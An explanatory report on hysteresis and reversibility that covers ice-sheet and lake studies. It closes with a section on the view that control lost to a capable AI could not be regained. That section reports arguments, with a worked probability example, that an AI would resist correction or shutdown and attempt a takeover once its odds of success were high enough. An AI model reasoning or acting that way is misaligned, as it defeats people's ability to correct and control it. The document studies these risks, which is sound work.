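When the climate was cooled back to its pre-industrial temperature, the equilibrium ice volume was almost the same as at the start, but the ice was in different places. West Antarctica's grounding lines did not return to their present positions until the temperature was at least 1 °C below pre-industrial. The slow run regained the original volume only at about −3 °C, and most grounding lines came close to their old positions at about −4 °C. The last ice age was about that cold, which led Garbe and colleagues to suggest that today's ice sheet may be a legacy of it. If so, the ice is where it is because the climate warmed from an ice age,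 and an ice sheet that grew from bare rock in the same climate would look different.

The global temperature can fall below its pre-industrial value, and often has, whereas a lake's phosphorus input cannot fall below zero. In this model, the loss of West Antarctic ice is therefore a case of hysteresis that cooling alone could reverse, though the temperature would have to fall well below the level at which the loss began.

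### Separate thresholds for separate basins

*Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues, 2026) later simulated each of Antarctica's 18 drainage basins separately. A drainage basin is the area from which ice flows to one stretch of coast. Some basins lost ice gradually as the temperature rose, while others had a threshold beyond which large parts disintegrated. The first threshold, possibly as low as 1 to 2 °C of warming, sets off the long-term collapse of about 40% of the West Antarctic ice that rests below sea level. Similar ice in East Antarctica, which holds enough water to raise the oceans by about 5 metres, could become unstable at 2 to 5 °C.

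The Ronne basin and the Amundsen Sea basin, which contains the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers, have the lowest thresholds. Both might already be past their tipping points at today's warming of roughly 1.3 °C, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026). An average threshold for the whole continent would hide this. Ice loss in one basin can also destabilise its neighbours.

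Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They paused the warming whenever the ice sheet was losing more than 40 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of the recent rate of loss, and resumed it once the ice had settled. Under steady warming, a sudden collapse is spread over a range of temperatures, whereas this method shows it at a single temperature. They found 12 such collapses, each raising sea level by at least half a metre. Nine were in the basins of East Antarctica, where earlier researchers had mostly blamed surface melting. In these simulations, the marine ice sheet instability caused most of the collapses there too.

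The ice regrew in about 15 jumps and did not retrace its retreat. It first formed separate caps on mountain tops, which then merged. An ice cap loses most of its ice at the edges, where the surface is low and the flow is fast. When two caps join, some of their edges become interior, the losses shrink relative to the snowfall, and the merged cap grows without further cooling. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues call this the *perimeter feedback*. It also helps ice spread across a bay, because a straight front is shorter than an indented coastline.

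The order of return therefore depends on the shape of the land. Wilkes was the first of the large East Antarctic basins to collapse and the last to regrow. The Aurora basin collapsed at 8.6 °C of warming but did not regrow until warming fell to 2.6 °C. As warming fell from 8 to 3.8 °C, only enough ice regrew to lower sea level by about 8 metres, because the sea was still too warm for the ice to advance beyond the coast. An observer would have seen little recovery during that period, even though the temperature was approaching the next threshold for regrowth.

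The preprint also includes a smaller and more realistic reversal, in which the temperature returned to its pre-industrial value from 2.3 °C, just past the point at which West Antarctica collapses. Sea level still rose by up to another metre. Snowfall decreased as the air cooled, while the ocean remained too warm for the lost ice to return.

### What past ice ages can show

Temperature, the driver in this case, has risen and fallen repeatedly over the last 800,000 years, through eight cycles of ice ages and warmer *interglacials*. In *Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping in the last 800,000 years*, Chandler, Langebroek and colleagues (2025) ran an ice-sheet model through all eight cycles, using temperatures reconstructed from ice cores. They also started separate runs from points along the way, holding the climate constant in each to see what state the ice sheet would settle into.

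In these simulations the West Antarctic ice sheet had two stable states, one with most of its ice and one without. It collapsed when the surrounding deep ocean was between 0 and 0.25 °C warmer than today, which eventually raised sea level by more than 4 metres. It recovered only when the ocean was 1.25 to 1.5 °C colder than today, and the recovery typically took over 10,000 years. In two of the three versions of the model, the ice sheet collapsed even if the ocean stayed at today's temperature.

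The ice could stay in its old state for up to 2,000 years after the ocean crossed the threshold before it collapsed. During one interglacial, between about 240,000 and 190,000 years ago, the ocean was warm enough to cause a collapse but cooled before one happened. Chandler and colleagues think the present ice sheet is in a similar position, at or very near an overshoot that could still end with or without a collapse.

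The two stable states in this work are a result of the model, although the temperatures come from the geological record. Physical evidence of a collapse is mixed. Sea-floor sediments clearly show that the West Antarctic ice sheet retreated in past interglacials, but not how far. The genomes of Antarctic octopuses suggest that populations now separated by the ice once mixed across open water, which supports a full collapse in the last interglacial, about 125,000 years ago. Studies of old ice exposed at the surface also support a full collapse then. However, sea salt in an ice core from near the Ronne Ice Shelf indicates that the shelf, which disappears in the simulations, may have survived that period.

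Sea level is another check on the model, but a weak one. The simulated ice loss in the last interglacial, equivalent to about 5 metres of sea level, falls within the estimated Antarctic contribution of 3.6 to 8.7 metres. But Chandler and colleagues chose their model settings partly so that the ice sheet would lose a plausible amount then, so the agreement is not independent evidence. They are also less confident in their simulations of cold climates, where the model produces too small an ice sheet. This affects the return threshold more than the collapse threshold, because the ice sheet returns in a colder climate.

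If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed 125,000 years ago, it has regrown since, so enough cooling can reverse its loss. But it regrew during an ice age, so this doesn't show that a return to pre-industrial temperatures would be enough.

Some researchers have used the geological record to argue that models exaggerate hysteresis. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) pointed to the mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, when sea level rose and fell by at least 20 to 40 metres, far more than in the ice-sheet models of the time. Its calculations therefore assumed no hysteresis, as an extreme case to compare with the models. The swings are good evidence that those models were too sluggish, but weaker evidence about the width of the hysteresis loop, because they don't show whether the ice melted and regrew at the same temperature. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues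 found that making the ice more sensitive to the ocean widened the loop.

### How far the thresholds move with model settings

| Simulations | West Antarctica collapses at | West Antarctica returns at |
|---|---|---|
| Garbe and colleagues | about 2 °C above pre-industrial | 1 °C or more below pre-industrial |
| Chandler and colleagues | ocean 0 to 0.25 °C warmer than today | ocean 1.25 to 1.5 °C colder than today |
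| Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues | just under 2.3 °C above pre-industrial | only partly at pre-industrial temperature |

The table mixes ocean and global temperatures, and converting between them is uncertain. Garbe and colleagues assume that the ocean around Antarctica warms by 0.7 °C for each degree of global warming, while Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues assume 0.45 °C. The gap of 1.25 to 1.75 °C that Chandler and colleagues found in ocean temperature would be 1.8 to 2.5 °C of global temperature on the first assumption and 2.8 to 3.9 °C on the second. All three groups still find that West Antarctica regrows at a lower temperature than it collapses at, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because two of the groups share a model and several members.

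Adding the ocean to the models made the largest difference to the collapse threshold. Garbe and colleagues cite a 1994 simulation in which only the air warmed. West Antarctica survived in it until the region had warmed by about 8 °C, which they convert to more than 4 °C globally. In their own model, the exact threshold for West Antarctica was still highly sensitive to grid resolution and other settings. Changing the settings altered the ice volume by the equivalent of about 5.5 metres of sea level on average, and by up to about 12 metres at 7 to 8 °C of warming. In *Authors response to RC1*, their reply to a referee, Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues say that the exact thresholds cannot be established with present methods.

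The width of the loop, measured as the largest temperature difference between retreat and regrowth at the same ice volume, is also poorly known. It is about 2.5 °C in the equilibrium runs of Garbe and colleagues and 4.5 °C in the preprint. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices that follow recent studies. They let tides push seawater under the ice at the grounding line, where it melts the ice, and they used a friction law under which fast-flowing ice meets less resistance.

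They also disagree with Garbe and colleagues about whether cooling alone would bring back today's ice sheet. In their model, no amount of cooling is enough unless sea level also falls, as it did when ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. If they are right, regrowing all of the lost ice depends on ice sheets in the Northern Hemisphere as well as on local cooling.

A second referee asked what would happen if the climate cooled before the bedrock had finished rising. Any cooling that people might bring about would be closer to that case than to a slow cooling from equilibrium. *Authors response to RC2* defends the result by citing the role of sea level, but this does not show what a quick reversal would do. The referee also suspected that the long delay before ice advanced beyond the coast might be an artefact of the model. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues replied that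 the delay comes mostly from how they represent melting by the ocean, and that they were running further tests.

Neither Garbe and colleagues nor Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues include the extra sunlight that dark rock and open water absorb once the ice has gone. Leloup, Quiquet and colleagues (2025) included it in *Hysteresis of the Antarctic ice sheet with a coupled climate-ice-sheet model* and found that it widened the hysteresis loop. Once carbon dioxide crossed certain levels, their simulated ice sheet either vanished completely or regrew almost completely. They warn that models without this feedback may overestimate the threshold for losing the ice.

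*The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds* (Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) found that fast warming can tip the ice at a lower temperature than very slow warming does, especially where the solid Earth is stiffer. The water under an ice shelf may also show hysteresis. In *Bistability of ice-shelf cavity circulation and melt under coastal polynya forcing* (2026), that water switched between a cold and a warm state as the amount of salt entering the sea surface changed, and it switched back at a different amount. Melting from below could therefore continue after conditions offshore had returned to normal.

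Greenland is a partial check, because its ice lies in a different setting and the model used also simulates the atmosphere, ocean and vegetation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet*, the ice sheet has four steady states in a pre-industrial climate, at full volume and at about 50%, 30% and 20% of it. Once the volume falls below a critical level between 70% and 83%, the ice shrinks to the next smaller state even if the temperature returns to its original value. The simulations started from different volumes of ice, so they do not show how much warming would cause such a loss.

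### Why the time to regrow matters

Even if cooling could restore all the ice, the loss would last a very long time. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Scientists say next few years vital to securing the future* (2025), reversing a West Antarctic collapse would require several thousand years of temperatures at or below the pre-industrial level. No government has kept to a policy for anything like that long, and one that abandoned the effort halfway through might have to start again.

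Ice sheets grow slowly because they depend on snowfall, but they can lose ice quickly when it flows into the sea. *Intense Ocean Warming, Even If Temporary, Could Trigger Major Antarctic Ice Loss* (2026), a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, describes simulations in which extreme ocean warming caused 14 large ice streams to retreat. After the warming was removed, the ocean could cool within a few decades, but the ice streams kept retreating for centuries.

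About a billion people live less than 10 metres above sea level. A rise of 4 metres from West Antarctica would probably take centuries or longer, so many of them or their descendants would have time to build defences or move. They would have to do so whether the ice returned in 10,000 years or never. Chandler and colleagues therefore treat the collapse as effectively irreversible for decisions about coasts, although the ice does come back in their simulations.

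## The case that reversal often works

Lake Veluwe and the West Antarctic ice sheet are well known partly because they seem to resist reversal, so they are a poor guide to how often reversal fails. There are two reasons to expect it to succeed. Many ecosystems may have no threshold, in which case they recover along the same path when the driver is reduced. And a system that does have a threshold can cross it for a while without lasting change if the driver falls back in time. Scaling AI back would therefore restore human control whenever people chose to do it if control had no threshold, but they would have to act before a deadline if it had one.

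### Lakes that follow their nutrients

In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) looked for alternative stable states in shallow lakes, the ecosystem ecologists most often cite as having them. They collected 2,986 summer averages from 780 lakes in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States, all with a mean depth of less than 3 metres. For each summer, they compared the phosphorus and nitrogen in the water with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that shows how much algae is present.

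Lakes with the same nutrient levels can differ widely in any one summer. For example, a long winter under ice can favour larger zooplankton and leave the water clearer the following year. Davidson and colleagues therefore averaged each lake's data over two, three, four and five years. If every lake were in one of two stable states, averaging would cancel out the yearly variation and leave two separate groups of lakes. If each lake's condition simply depended on its nutrient level, the scatter would shrink towards a single line.

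Davidson and colleagues used three tests to tell these outcomes apart. If the lakes have two alternative states, a single line should explain no more of the variation when the data are averaged over longer periods, the lakes should form two clusters around that line, and the distribution of chlorophyll values should have two peaks. If they have only one state, the line should fit better as the averaging period lengthens, and there should be one cluster and one peak. They tried the tests on simulated lakes, some with alternative states and some without, and the tests reliably distinguished the two kinds. The real lakes matched the simulated lakes without alternative states on all three tests.

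| Data | Number of lakes | Variation in algae explained by phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Single summers, all lakes | 902 | 44% |
| Single summers, lakes with five years of data | 99 | 70% |
| Five-year averages, the same lakes | 99 | 83% |

Averaging accounts for only 13 of the 39 percentage points in the rise from 44% to 83%. The rest comes from the change in the sample, because only 99 lakes had enough data for five-year averages, and in those lakes phosphorus already explained 70% of the variation in single summers. Still, averages over two to five years all fitted better than single summers from the same lakes, whereas in the simulated lakes with two states, longer averages did not improve the fit.

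Davidson and colleagues also reinterpret the evidence from fish removal, which earlier researchers took as support for two stable states. Where managers removed fish without also reducing nutrients, long-term records show the water gradually becoming turbid again over five to ten years. Under the older theory, one would expect a sudden relapse, even if those lakes had too many nutrients for a stable clear state, as a defender could argue.

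Broader surveys support the same conclusion. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met the criteria for a true regime shift. They also cite a meta-analysis by Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) of how ecosystems respond to environmental pressure. It rarely detected thresholds, and ecosystems most often changed progressively as the pressure increased.

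### What the lake data could miss

Chlorophyll measures only algae, but a lake's state also includes its plants, fish and suspended mud. In Lake Veluwe, algae fell promptly after the phosphorus cut, but mud kept the water turbid. Someone who measured only chlorophyll would conclude that the lake had followed its phosphorus load, even though it is the best-documented case of hysteresis in a lake.

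Davidson and colleagues compared algae with the phosphorus already in the water, not with the phosphorus entering the lake. If sediment keeps releasing phosphorus after the input falls, both phosphorus and algae stay high. Such a lake would stay on the fitted line even if no cut in the input could clear it. The result is therefore good evidence against feedbacks that hold algae at two different levels for the same nutrients in the water, but it has little bearing on the recycling of phosphorus, which causes irreversibility in the model by Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock.

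The tests would also detect alternative states more easily when the gap between them is large. In the main simulation the gap was easy to see, because turbid lakes had more than three times as much algae as clear lakes with the same nutrients. At 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, the averages were 170 and 40 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre. Random scatter was about 60% of the average for a single summer and about 28% for a five-summer average. If the turbid state had only 50% more algae than the clear state, the two humps would merge into one even with five-summer averages. This would still be hysteresis, though such a small gap might not matter much to people who swim in the lake.

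The simulated lakes also had two states at every nutrient level, whereas the theory predicts two states only over a middle range. Davidson and colleagues repeated their analysis on a narrower range of nutrients. The line fitted less well there, although averaging over more years still mostly improved the fit. Only 27 lakes in that range had five-year averages, too few to rule out two groups with much confidence.

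Pooling many lakes can hide thresholds in individual ones. Suppose 100 lakes each turn turbid abruptly, but at phosphorus levels spread evenly between 50 and 200 micrograms per litre. The average amount of algae would rise in a nearly straight line, and a search for one common threshold would find nothing. To guard against this, Davidson and colleagues also examine how the lakes scatter around the line. But when they simulated lakes with only occasional, unstable shifts to another state, the results looked most like those from lakes with no alternative states. A small minority of hysteretic lakes among the 902 could go unnoticed in the same way.

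Noise is a more general problem for the surveys. Failing to detect a threshold is weak evidence that there is none, unless the data were good enough to reveal one. Many ecological records are short and variable, and few cover both a rise and a fall in the driver. But short, noisy records also weaken the evidence for the 135 reported regime shifts, because they can make a gradual change look abrupt.

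These objections narrow the conclusion but don't overturn it. In most shallow lakes, algae probably decline when the nutrients in the water decline, and a claim of hysteresis in a particular lake should rest on evidence from that lake. The decline may take a long time. Davidson and colleagues note that fish and plants respond with delays of 10 to 15 years, because fish live long, seeds survive in the mud and sediment changes slowly.

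*Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* reports a laboratory experiment that suggests why some ecosystems show more hysteresis than others. The experimenters kept bacteria and single-celled predators in jars of water, warmed them from 15 to 25 °C and cooled them again. Some jars were open to the air, some received a measured amount of air, and some were sealed. In the open jars, fresh oxygen quickly replaced what the organisms used, so they had little effect on their environment. In the sealed jars, their effect was strong, and so was the hysteresis. However, stronger feedback did not produce more distinct states, and the experiment used only one speed of warming, so the organisms may just have lagged behind the temperature. If the result holds more widely, we should expect hysteresis mainly where little comes in from outside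 to offset what the organisms do.

### How long a system can stay past its threshold

The other argument accepts that thresholds exist. Close to its threshold, the cubic equation from the opening section behaves like a simpler one:

dx/dt = r + x²

Here the threshold is at r = 0. When r is −0.04, the stable state is at −0.2 and the divide is at +0.2. As r rises to zero, the two meet and disappear, as before. Beyond the threshold x keeps increasing, slowly at first. If r falls below zero again, the stable state and the divide reappear. x then returns to the stable state if the divide is already above it or overtakes it, but continues to increase if it has moved too far for the divide to catch up.

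Suppose r rises and falls along a parabola, with a peak of R and a total time t above zero. At a time s after the peak, r = R − 4Rs²/t². In the borderline case x moves in a straight line, x = Rs, from the stable state to the divide. Putting this into the equation gives

R = R − 4Rs²/t² + R²s²

This holds at every moment only if R² = 4R/t², or

R × t² = 4

If R × t² is smaller than 4, the system returns to its old state, but if it is larger, x diverges even though the driver has come back.

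With a peak excess of 0.01, t² can be at most 400, so the driver can spend up to 20 time units above the threshold. At exactly 20 units, x is at −0.1 when the driver crosses the threshold and at +0.1 when the driver crosses back. x would fall back if the driver stayed above the threshold for 19 units and run away if it stayed for 21. Quadrupling the peak excess to 0.04 lowers the limit on t² to 100, which halves the time allowed to 10 units. In the cubic equation, where the feedback near the threshold is somewhat stronger, a peak excess of 0.01 allows about 15 units.

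Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the general form:

d × R × t² ≤ 16

The constant d describes how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances near its threshold. It is the squared recovery rate divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, and it equals 4 in the equation above.

Ritchie and colleagues tried the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land is warmer than the ocean, which draws in moist wind. The moisture releases heat as it condenses into rain, which warms the air over the land and strengthens the wind. Haze and changes in land cover can weaken this loop by reflecting more sunlight. In the model, the monsoon shuts down if the region reflects more than about 53% of incoming sunlight, compared with 47% today. If reflectivity peaks half a percentage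 point above the threshold, it can stay above the threshold for about 30 years and the monsoon still recovers. If it peaks two percentage points above, the limit is about 15 years, so four times the excess halves the time, consistent with the law. They offer these figures as an illustration, not as guidance for policy.

In all of these cases the driver has to fall some way below the original threshold, because at a value only just below it the divide could still be on the wrong side of x. The driver does not have to fall as far as the return threshold, because the system never settles in its other state. The law applies only while the system has lost its old stable state but has not yet moved far from it, so it does not apply to a lake that has already turned turbid.

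Using the law also requires a value for d. Ritchie and colleagues suggest estimating it from how quickly fluctuations in a record die away, but the estimate also depends on how far the system is from its threshold. That distance is among the least certain numbers for ice sheets and most lakes.

### When the law fails

The derivation assumes a slowly changing driver, a small excess and no random disturbances. The inverse-square law is still a good approximation if random disturbances are small enough. But if the driver moves very slowly compared with the strength of the disturbances, Ritchie and colleagues calculate that tipping becomes almost certain, because the system spends so long in a state where a small push can tip it.

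Large excesses are more dangerous than the inverse-square law implies. In *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) found that the law holds roughly as long as the peak excess is no larger than the safety margin the system had beforehand. Beyond that, the safe time shrinks faster, in many cases in proportion to 1/R instead of 1/√R, where R is the peak excess.

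If r in dx/dt = r + x² jumps from −1 to 5 and later jumps back, the system returns to its old state as long as the jump lasts less than 0.38 time units. The inverse-square law gives a limit of 0.89. If r jumps to 20 instead, the limit falls to 0.10, about a quarter as long, where the law predicts half. With a small excess, x spends most of its time moving slowly past the point where the old state used to be, which leaves plenty of time to bring r back down. When the excess R is large, x moves at a speed of at least R throughout, so there is no slow stretch.

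Evidence from small overshoots may be misleading about large ones, because the same property of a system can have opposite effects in the two. *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (Soons, Grafke and colleagues, 2025) studies the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water northward. In its simplified model, a closer link between air and sea temperature makes the circulation more stable during a small overshoot near the threshold but less stable during a large one.

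### Systems that push each other past a threshold

People do not control every driver directly. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extended the law to pairs of systems in which a slow one drives a fast one. As the slow system collapses, it can temporarily push the fast one past its threshold. Whether the fast system then recovers depends on how strongly the two are linked and how different their speeds are.

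In one model, a weaker Atlantic circulation reduces rainfall over the Amazon. As the circulation collapses, it briefly drops below its final level, and rainfall drops with it. If the strength of the link between circulation and rainfall is below 0.55, in the model's units, the rainforest never crosses its threshold. At 0.57 it crosses and recovers, but at 0.62 it turns to savanna. The plausible range for the link runs from 0 to 0.88, so the forest would cross its threshold and recover in only a small part of that range.

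The other model links the Greenland ice sheet to the Atlantic circulation through meltwater, which makes the northern Atlantic less salty and weakens the current. The effect depends on how fast the ice melts, and a slower collapse spreads the same water over a longer time, so the peak flow of meltwater is lower. At the estimated link strength, the circulation never reaches its threshold if Greenland takes more than about 2,355 years to collapse. If the collapse takes between 1,810 and 2,355 years, the circulation crosses its threshold but recovers. If the ice sheet collapses faster than that, the circulation collapses too. Present estimates of the model's parameters put Greenland among the slower cases.

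The criterion worked well for Greenland but was too optimistic for the Amazon, except when the circulation collapsed very slowly. The dip in the circulation was too large and lopsided to resemble a parabola. Both models are also highly simplified, leave out random disturbances and allow influence in only one direction. But they show that whether an overshoot is safe in one system can depend on the speed of another system, which may be much harder to reverse than the original driver.

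### Temporary warming above Greenland's threshold

Greenland has enough ice to raise sea level by about 7 metres. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, used two ice-sheet models to see what happens if the climate passes Greenland's threshold and then cools. They warmed the simulated climate for a century, to as much as 6.4 °C above its pre-industrial temperature, then cooled it over periods of 100 to 10,000 years and ran the models for about another 100,000 years.

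The threshold for abrupt loss of the ice sheet was 1.7 °C in one model and 2.3 °C in the other. But if the temperature peaked in 2100 and fell to 1.5 °C or less by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models, however high the peak was. In the long run it added less than a metre to sea level. If the temperature instead settled above the threshold, the ice eventually disappeared, even when the peak was no higher.

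The highest peaks exceeded the threshold by two to four times the margin that Greenland had at the start. The inverse-square law is unreliable for overshoots that large, so the evidence that they are safe comes from the simulations. The ice survived because a century or two is too short to melt it. Even at the highest temperature, with no cooling, it took several thousand years to disappear.

Slower cooling led to much worse outcomes. The table shows the results for a return to 0.5 °C above pre-industrial, roughly the temperature of the late twentieth century.

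| Time taken to cool | Highest sea-level rise from Greenland along the way |
|---|---|
| Less than 500 years | about 0.5 m |
| 1,000 years | up to 1.25 m |
| 5,000 years | 7 m in one model, after the highest peaks |
| 10,000 years | at least 5 m in one model and 7 m in the other, after the highest peaks |

In all these cases the ice sheet eventually grew back. When the temperature returned to a higher level, the two models gave different results. In one, the ice always regrew to the volume it would have had if the temperature had risen directly to its final level, so this model showed an abrupt threshold and slow recovery but no hysteresis. In the other, ice that had melted completely during a long overshoot did not fully return at temperatures up to about 0.5 °C below the threshold, which is hysteresis in the strict sense.

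Even the full regrowth at 0.5 °C is in doubt. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology describes simulations in which the ice keeps shrinking, even at pre-industrial temperature, once it has lost the equivalent of about 1.3 to 2.2 metres of sea level. Cooling within 1,000 years would keep the loss just below 1.3 metres, so the case for cooling early holds under either model, while the case for waiting 5,000 years and counting on regrowth depends on which model is right.

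Newer simulations support the idea that the ice sheet can stop shrinking more clearly than the idea that it can fully regrow. Feenstra, Vizcaino and colleagues (2025), in *Role of elevation feedbacks and ice sheet–climate interactions*, used a model in which the ice sheet and the global climate affect each other. They raised carbon dioxide to four times its pre-industrial level over 140 years and kept it there for another two centuries, by which time Greenland had lost enough ice to raise sea level by 1.1 metres. They then returned carbon dioxide to its original level over 27 years. The ice sheet stopped losing mass while the world was still 2 °C warmer than before, partly because its edge had retreated from the sea and fewer icebergs broke off. But it had regrown only a little by the end of the run, more than 500 years later. The model leaves out melting of the glaciers by warmer seawater,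 which could make the halt look easier than it would be.

This simulation also shows a delay that Bochow and colleagues bypassed by setting the temperature directly. People can change emissions and perhaps remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the temperature responds later. This delay may help explain why *Long-term future Greenland ice loss determined by peak global warming* emphasizes peak warming, whereas Bochow and colleagues found that the final temperature mattered more. The newer paper starts from emissions scenarios and covers the next 10,000 years. In such scenarios, a higher peak probably also means more carbon dioxide left in the air and a longer time above the threshold.

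Delhasse, Kittel and Beckmann (2025), in *Exploring the Greenland Ice Sheet's response to future atmospheric warming-threshold scenarios*, also place a critical level at 2.3 °C and see potential for recovery if the climate cools. Their simulations cover only 200 years, so they show the early response but not the ice sheet's final state. Evidence from past warm periods depends less on projections. Inside Climate News' *Greenland's Nearing a Climate Tipping Point* describes a study concluding that both the size and duration of past warming affected how much ice Greenland lost. The ice kept shrinking for a time after temperatures began to fall, partly because melting had exposed darker ice that absorbed more heat.

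### Slow systems leave time to turn back

If everything in a system happens ten times faster, its recovery rate is ten times higher and d is a hundred times larger, so by the inverse-square law the safe time for the same excess is a tenth as long. That is why a simulated monsoon can spend only 15 or 30 years past its threshold, while a simulated Greenland ice sheet can spend centuries there, and West Antarctica up to 2,000 years in the simulations by Chandler and colleagues. Niklas Boers, who worked on the Greenland simulations, made the same point about the ice sheet's slow response in The Business Standard's *Reversing warming may stop Greenland ice sheet collapse*. According to the same article, rainforests and ocean currents can change much faster.

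The drawback of a slow system is that it still looks healthy when much of the time available to act has gone. In the Greenland simulations, ice loss peaked while the climate was already cooling, so a government that waited for severe losses before acting would have made further losses unavoidable. Damage is visible sooner in a fast system, but there may be no time left to respond.

Whether reversal works depends on how quickly people can reverse the driver compared with how quickly the system responds. The Greenland ice sheet responds over centuries, but the safest scenarios for it assume that the world can cool by as much as 5 °C in one century, which would require removing carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale. The monsoon responds far more quickly, but the haze that threatens it is regional pollution, which Ritchie and colleagues think countries could cut quickly without a worldwide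 agreement. The monsoon may therefore be easier to rescue than the ice sheet, even though it responds faster.

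## The view that control lost to a capable AI could not be regained

To restore a lake, managers usually start by lowering the driver. Some researchers believe that people who had lost control to a capable AI could not take even that first step, because the AI would stop them. On this view, an active loss of control would be permanent.

The idea is older than the AI industry. According to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would one day be in charge. Within ten years another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts losing control to AI as an existential catastrophe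 even if people survive, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the starkest position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has warned in particular about AI systems that try to preserve themselves.

### From conflicting goals to a permanent loss

The argument has five steps:

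1. People build an AI that is good at reaching goals, and some of its goals conflict with what people want.
2. The AI has reason to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, because either would make it less likely to reach those goals.
3. At some point it is capable enough to succeed.
4. Once it has succeeded, the people who would scale it back no longer have the power to do so.
5. The knowledge of how to build such systems remains, so people who managed to stop one would still face the next.

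The second step can hold even if the AI doesn't fear death or want power. An AI whose only goal is to win contracts for a company will win none after someone switches it off, so staying on is useful to it. Bostrom calls aims like this instrumental, meaning they help with almost any final goal.

An AI that has a reason to resist correction may still cooperate if a takeover is unlikely to work. Suppose an AI reaches its goal if it keeps running unchanged and fails if people correct it. If it cooperates, there is a 30% chance that they will correct it, so it has a 70% chance of reaching its goal. If it tries to take control and fails, they shut it down. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if a takeover has less than a 70% chance of working. If that chance rises from 60% to 80%, the AI switches from cooperation to takeover without any change in its goals.

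People can reverse the change until the AI acts. If better defences lower the chance of a successful takeover back to 60%, cooperation becomes the better choice again, but defences added after a successful takeover come too late. People who hold this view find little reassurance in a record of good behaviour, because an AI waiting for better odds would have the same record. In the same example, a greater likelihood of correction makes resistance more attractive. An AI that expects a 60% chance of correction does better to attempt a takeover once its odds of success pass 40%.

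Yudkowsky calls the first use of a system that could take over the "first critical try". *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) does not claim that aligning such a system is impossible in principle, and says that people might manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but a failed critical try rules out another one. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), a commenter compares this to the Viking spacecraft on Mars, which engineers could no longer control once they had lost the only channel for correcting it. Another commenter contrasts a critical try with an approaching asteroid, which sets a deadline but, if people spot it early enough, leaves time for a second mission should the first one miss.

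Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before the critical try. Yudkowsky's defenders agree, but doubt that people would learn enough. The two sides disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and knowing that a failure would be final does not settle that question.

### Losing command of the driver

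A lake manager can still control the phosphorus input whatever the state of the water, and can dredge the lake if cutting the input to zero doesn't clear it. An AI that had taken control, however, could block both a reduction in its authority and any further intervention.

A small model shows the difference:

dx/dt = r − x

Here x is the power that AI systems hold, and r is the capability and authority that people give them. Each value of r has only one resting state, x = r, so there are no alternative stable states and no hysteresis. An added rule lets people change r only while x is below 1. If they raise r from 0.9 to 1.1, x climbs and passes 1 after about 0.7 time units. Until then, they can reverse the whole change by lowering r. Afterwards r stays at 1.1, and x settles there too. Nobody can lower r at that point, but if someone outside the system could lower it to 0.5, x would fall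 to 0.5 as smoothly as algae decline in a lake without a threshold.

This irreversibility differs from hysteresis. The state would still follow the driver, but people could no longer adjust the driver, like the loudspeaker's owner when the amplifier is behind a locked door. A mathematician could count the ability to set r as part of the state, and the enlarged system would then have two lasting conditions, one with people in command and one without. But after a takeover people would have no driver they could reduce, so looking for a return threshold would be pointless. The width of the loops in lakes and ice sheets is therefore no evidence for or against this view.

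### A point of no return before any visible takeover

In the model, people lose command when x reaches 1, though x keeps rising afterwards. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the real point of no return could likewise come years before AI visibly runs anything. He defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly.

In the first scenario, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it (give it goals that fit what people want). Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. Conquest by such an AI might take years, but only another unaligned AI could oppose it. In the second, many narrower systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools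 have made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously. The last two do not require any AI to resist correction, and the second is close to a loss of control through dependence.

People therefore have less time to act than a forecast of takeover suggests. If a takeover is fifteen years away but the point of no return is five years away, a plan that needs ten years to work is too slow. The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website quotes Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. He advises focusing on when people can still act rather than on when the event happens.

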